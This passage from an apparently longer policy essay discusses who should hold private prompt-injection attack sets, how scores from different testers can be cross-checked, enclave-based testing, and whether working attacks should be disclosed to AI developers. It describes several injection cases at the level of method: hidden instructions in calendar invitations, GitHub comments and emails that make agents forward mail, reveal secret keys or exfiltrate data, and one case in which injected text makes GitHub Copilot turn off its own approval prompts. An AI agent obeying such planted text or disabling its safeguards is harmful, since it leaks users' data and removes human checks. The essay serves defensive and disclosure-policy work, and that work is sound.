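Outsiders could repeat some of the judging. The Arena's judges don't see the attacker's text, so a custodian could publish the transcripts they graded for anyone to grade again. The custodian would first have to check that no agent had quoted its attacker. Public scenarios and judges can reveal gaps in the scoring rules, but outsiders need the real transcripts to measure how often those gaps affected a score.

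### A second custodian

A second body that holds the same attack set, as UK AISI and CAISI do for the Arena, can rerun it and catch false or mistaken scores, but it will repeat any flaw in the set. A body with its own attacks, scenarios and judge can test whether the result depends on one company's choices.

Gray Swan's tracker and FrontierBreach come close to the second arrangement, though nobody planned it. Their scores overlap for at least three models.

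| Model | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attacks | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

The two tests rank the Google models in opposite order, but the difference between the models is tiny. FrontierBreach's rates are consistent with 210 trials per model, so the gap between Argon and Carbon would be nine successes against five. Both tests separate the Google models from Kimi by a wide margin. Claude Opus 5 was also much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol on both Gray Swan's July injection test and FrontierBreach. Attack success rates were 2.0% against 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, and 10.0% against 33.3% on FrontierBreach.

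The agreement is stronger evidence because the companies' interests differ. Gray Swan earns most of its money from the laboratories, while PromptArmor advertises how often it breaks their models. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both companies had taken their attacks from the same public contests. Neither comparison verifies the exact percentages, since the tests use different tasks and settings.

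### Testing inside a sealed machine

Confidential computing is meant to stop a developer's servers from reading the attacks, which commitments and audits do not do. It runs code in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Special hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code is running inside, so a remote party can check the code before sending it any secrets.

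In August 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenMined and others reported the first such test of a company's unreleased model weights against unpublished prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which anyone can use, although Google keeps its weights private. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts, and AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, used reserve prompts from the industry group MLCommons. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the arrangement worked.

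An ordinary enclave protects one user from the company that owns the computer. Here two parties shared the machine, and each had secrets to keep from the other, including some of the code. OpenMined's software divides that code into small pieces. Each side may hide the pieces that contain trade secrets, but a hidden piece may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides approve the program, the encrypted prompts and weights go in, and the answers go only to the party both named in advance. In its own run, AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself.

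The pilot did not fully meet this design. Some of Google's code stayed hidden without the restrictions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the underlying system software to confirm that it matched. AVERI therefore had to trust Google for part of the guarantee that its prompts stayed hidden from Google. All methods of this kind also require trust in the maker of the secure hardware, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would require less trust, but it would be several orders of magnitude slower, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

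MINT Research reports that the enclave added less than 5% computing overhead and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Scale is a bigger obstacle, since the pilot's model fitted on a single graphics processor. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used a small public model in place of a real product.

An injection test would be harder to seal than a list of prompts. An agent calls tools over several steps, so the simulated mailbox, the tools and any language model that acts as a judge would all have to run inside the enclave or through an approved channel. The developer's separate filters would also have to be included, or the score would measure the bare model and not the product customers use.

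The published pilot also gave readers no score, because Google received a confidential report and the partners published only the method. The enclave can give a reader good reason to believe that a developer has not seen the attacks, but it cannot make anyone publish the results.

### Who should pay

None of these checks removes the custodian's commercial interest, which AVERI has tried to address separately. It refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives, although it accepts model-usage credits from six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the Gemini pilot. To finance audits on a larger scale, he has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

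Under that rule, a laboratory could pay for an injection test but would not choose who runs it, whether Gray Swan, PromptArmor or anyone else. A custodian would then lose little by publishing a bad score. Someone else, perhaps a public institute, would have to choose the tester and would need the expertise to recognise a weak attack set. From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent audits and publish summaries. Those audits will cover compliance with the law, not resistance to injection, and according to MINT Research, the developers will commission them themselves.

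## Reporting working attacks to developers or keeping them secret

When a custodian proves that its attacks are strong, it also proves that it knows how to hijack products people are using. Security researchers have a settled practice for reporting flaws in ordinary software to developers, but custodians of private attack sets follow it only in part, because reporting an attack spoils the test that contains it.

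### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems, gives the usual reasons in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The private report lets the company protect its users, and publication keeps other security teams informed.

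A publication deadline pushes a company to act on a reported flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero team gives companies 90 days, and if a company fixes the flaw in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix so that users can install the update first. In 2025, Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires.

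Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reserves the right to publish its findings even when the vendor does not consider them vulnerabilities, and it offers to include the vendor's comment.

### Arguments for telling and for keeping quiet

Suppose a contestant writes a calendar invitation whose hidden instructions make five companies' assistants forward the user's mail to a stranger, and the attack is added to a private set. Two of the companies are the custodian's partners. Another runs a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. One has no address for such reports, and one publishes its model's weights, so businesses run the model on their own servers. An attack that works on this many assistants is plausible, since the Arena's fake control panel worked on nine models from several developers.

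Telling all five companies about the attack makes sense if it works on their products, criminals could find it too, and the companies can use the report to protect people.

An attack that succeeds in a contest may fail against the product on sale. Dziemian and colleagues tested models with the default filters off, and those filters might block the attack. The custodian can check by trying the attack on each product, but this also puts the attack text on the developers' servers.

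The Arena provides some evidence on whether criminals would find the same attack. A single contestant wrote every version of the control panel, which suggests that an attack can take a while to rediscover, but nine people wrote versions of the template with a harmless opening. Every competition attack is also known to at least one person outside the custodian's control, the contestant who wrote it.

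Keeping a working attack secret makes sense if the test helps people more than reporting the attack would. Buyers use test scores to choose the more resistant agent, and those scores become misleading if developers train on the test's attacks. Replacing attacks costs money, especially attacks that beat the most resistant models. As long as the test's custodian withholds an attack from developers, it also has to keep it from criminals.

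Both arguments depend on how well a fix stops attacks other than the reported one. A fix that blocks only the exact string lowers the score but protects few users, so disclosure damages a test most when fixes are this narrow.

Training on known attacks helped MetaSecAlign little against a long search for new ones, and it helped Gemini 2.5 considerably more. But Google trained Gemini on many attacks, so reporting a single attack string to a developer would probably achieve less.

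### Where the software model fails

A programmer who receives a report of a software flaw can usually find and correct the faulty code. With a prompt injection, there may be no faulty code to correct, because agents are meant to read text and act on it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features that Google would rather protect than disable.

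*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one prompt and calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence, because another prompt will appear, often the same day. It recommends treating injections like malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as possible, usually as a hash that identifies the file. It would keep private reports for flaws in an agent's architecture.

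The comparison with malware is only partly right. A hash helps defenders recognise a file that criminals copy unchanged, but changing one word of an injection changes its hash. Defenders would need the text itself, and publishing it would let any reader use the attack. The essay also understates what developers can do, since training can make attacks succeed less often even if it never rules them out. Its case for reporting flaws in an agent's architecture is much stronger, because a company can remove a tool the agent doesn't need, and attackers then can't exploit that tool however they word the injection.

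A 2026 case shows how partial the fixes can be. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the researcher Aonan Guan called Comment and Control. Guan and two colleagues hid instructions in titles and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub, where strangers can write. Three companies' agents read the instructions and revealed secret keys.

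| Agent | Reward | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with different text, though he had not tried a full bypass. By his account, Google's agent kept the same tools. If he is right about the fixes, publishing at a deadline alerted attackers to a weakness that the companies had only narrowed, whereas publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually prompts users to install an update.

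When an attack works on several companies' products, the companies need to announce their fixes on the same date, because the first announcement exposes the others. Software companies have managed this, but not easily. Researchers reported the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre to chip makers in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news got out about a week early.

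Users of a hosted model don't need Project Zero's extra 30 days to install a fix, because the company updates its own servers once for everybody. But many agents run partly on customers' machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies in Guan's case published an advisory, so customers who had stayed on an older version might never learn that they were at risk. The open-weight developer among the five has a harder problem, because it can release a better model but cannot replace the copies its customers already run.

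### What bounty programmes accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% paid bounties, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Ten companies, fewer than one in 25, explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, and four excluded them. These counts don't separate hidden instructions from those that a user types.

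Of the companies that excluded some AI flaws, eight wanted proof of a measurable security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch such flaws directly. These figures cover all AI flaws, not only injection, and the policies were changing quickly when Piao and colleagues collected them in 2025.

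Google's AI bug bounty programme seems to pay for the harm a prompt injection causes and not for the injection itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside the scope of the programme, which launched in October 2025. Yet OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists qualifying examples that include an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. To qualify, a custodian would therefore have to show that its attack does damage in the real product, and success in a simulated mailbox would not be enough.

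OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March. It accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. A threshold is reasonable because engineers need a reliable example to test a fix. But a 50% rule would exclude a malicious calendar invitation that works 30% of the time, even though a criminal who sent it to 1,000 users could expect to hijack about 300 assistants. A company could instead ask for the number of successes in, say, 50 tries and set the reward accordingly.

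Reporting AI flaws through bounty programmes does lead to some fixes. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that the company received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the programme's first year. About one in six led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of Google's wider programme. The reports covered several kinds of flaw, so the rate for injection alone could be different.

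### When an injection gets a CVE number

In June 2025 Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The attack started with an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could pick up the email, collect internal data and send it out through a link that the software loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and listed it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number, which security teams and scanning tools use to find affected products.

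EchoLeak suited the CVE catalogue because parts of the attack relied on ordinary software gaps, such as a filter for outside links that missed one way of writing them. Closing these gaps broke the attack, although Copilot still could not reliably tell instructions from data. In August 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE number for another flaw, which let injected text make GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval prompts. Microsoft also fixed this flaw by changing the software around the model.

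According to The Next Web, Comment and Control got no CVE number, although Anthropic had rated its part of the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Customers who may have needed to update their agents therefore got no notice that a scanner could use. Microsoft did give EchoLeak a CVE number, even though customers had nothing to install.

Most attacks in a private set would be hard to enter in the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. For example, if an attack template makes nine models treat an email as a control panel, there is no faulty component or corrected version to list. A CVE number would suit only attacks that depend on a particular product's tools or filters.

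### One report for many developers

Someone who finds an attack on five companies' agents must currently report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only the CERT Coordination Center and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or soon would, which affects how urgently a company must act. The paper found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

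In 2025, Longpre and others called for standard reports and a way to send them to every affected developer. FLARE-AI is a working version of that idea. The finder fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report. The system then produces a machine-readable report and, by default, stores nothing. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while building it, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

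FLARE-AI would help with the five-company attack. One submission could reach every company that has a channel, and a coordinator such as CERT could look for a contact at the company without one. But wide distribution makes the custodian's problem worse, because more recipients can train on the attack or leak it. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. The system is better suited to an outsider reporting one flaw than to a custodian with thousands of attacks in use.

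Developers may also hold attacks that work on their rivals' agents. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicts that coordinated disclosure will become necessary as AI systems grow more capable. The company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software, through methods that include code review and its own use of outside products. An attack string that OpenAI's trained attacker found against a competitor's agent would fit this policy awkwardly, because nobody would have found it by reading code.

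### Which companies the Arena tells

Under the Arena's release rules, as Dziemian describes them, the two partners would receive the five-company attack because it works on their models. The other three companies would have no stated right to it, even though their users face the same danger.

Google may have been in this position. The Arena paper does not name Google among the companies that helped design the scenarios, although contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,700 times. Google may have received those attacks anyway. A clearer rule would give every developer the attacks on its own models, whether or not it sponsors the contest. This would treat users equally, but each company would then have seen more of the benchmark.

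### Governments that hold attacks

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the Arena's full data, so the British and American governments hold working attacks on many companies' models. The closest precedent is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to report a software flaw it has found or keep it for intelligence and police work. Under a charter published in 2017, a board from intelligence, defence, law-enforcement and civilian departments reviews each flaw. It considers how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, whether it can be fixed and what the government would lose by disclosing it. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and the board reconsiders withheld flaws every year.

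Keeping a working attack secret is dangerous because it can leak. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 somebody leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

CAISI has a different reason for secrecy. It wants the data to build better tests, and it is part of the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency. But in its post on the competition, CAISI doesn't commit to reporting attacks to affected developers or promise not to pass them to other agencies. The companies that share data with CAISI and the contestants who write the attacks have good reason to want both commitments in writing.

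The board's questions would suit an institute that holds injections, with some changes. The institute would ask how much a fix would reduce the attack's success instead of whether a fix is possible. A yearly review is too slow because developers replace their models within months, and a quarterly review would match the Arena's planned editions. The likelihood of rediscovery deserves more weight than usual because the contestants already know the attacks.

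National interest complicates the decision when a foreign developer's agent is vulnerable. An American institute may be less inclined to warn a Chinese company than an American one. But if the Chinese company publishes its model's weights, American businesses may be running the model too, and keeping the attack secret leaves them vulnerable to it.

### Four compromises

The custodian can report the invitation to all five companies and remove it from the set. Every company can then work on a defence, and no later score includes an attack that the agent's developer has seen. The custodian has to retire the whole template, because training an agent on one version also prepares it for the others. Retiring the Arena's control panel template would mean removing 63 attacks, or about 2% of the benchmark if it includes all of them.

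Reporting even a few attacks can seriously weaken a benchmark. The few attacks collected from Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best to other models, so they are the most important to report. But they also account for about a third of the benchmark's successes against Opus 4.5. By reporting them, the custodian would give up the attacks that best test the most resistant agents and are hardest to replace.

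Researchers can disclose an attack technique but keep the exact strings secret, as Dziemian and colleagues did when they described their most reusable templates without printing them. All five companies can read the description, including the one with no reporting address, and each can write its own training examples from it. The unpublished strings can still be used to test whether the resulting defence works on wording the developer has not seen.

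A description also helps attackers, who can use it to write their own examples. Companies may not act on a report they cannot reproduce. According to The Next Web, GitHub at first dismissed Guan's finding partly because it could not reproduce it, even though he had a working attack. A custodian can avoid this problem by showing the attack string to each affected company's security team on condition that nobody trains on it, but outsiders cannot check that the team complies.

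The custodian can keep each edition secret for a fixed period and then give developers everything. If a new edition appears every quarter and the custodian also runs new models on the previous one, as it must to compare editions, an attack stays secret for about 180 days. That is twice Project Zero's deadline, which starts on the day Project Zero tells the company. Under this policy, the five companies would not know for six months that anything was wrong. The delay is easier to defend for an attack that only makes an agent write a misleading summary than for one that steals mail.

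The custodian can give developers half of the attacks and seal the rest, randomly assigning whole templates to one half or the other. Testing on the sealed half then shows whether disclosure helped. Suppose an agent's attack success rate (ASR) is 10% on both halves, and training on the disclosed half lowers the ASR there to 1%. If the ASR on the sealed half is still 9%, the agent has mostly learned to resist the disclosed attacks. If it falls to 4%, the training has made the agent more resistant to attacks it never saw.

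The published score would come from the sealed half, so it would be less precise. With 500 independent attacks instead of 1,000, the 95% interval around a 10% ASR widens from about ±1.9 points to ±2.6. The larger objection is that a random draw decides which users get protection. If the calendar invitation attack is assigned to the sealed half, customers of five companies stay exposed to it for the sake of the benchmark.

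The custodian could deal with this by committing to disclose, as an exception, any sealed attack that works on a product as sold and could cause serious harm, and to act faster if the attack affects several companies. Removing disclosed attacks makes the sealed half easier, so the custodian should publish how many it has removed and how each model scored with and without them.

The calendar invitation meets all of these conditions. The custodian would report it to the five companies on the same day, ask a coordinator to find the one with no contact address, and retire the template. It could set a common date 90 days later for publishing the technique, along with advice on which tools to restrict, which would also reach businesses running the open-weight model. It could withhold the string itself, because on that date there may be no safe version for users to switch to. Instead, it could retest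 the string and several rewordings on all five products and publish how often each one still forwards the mail.
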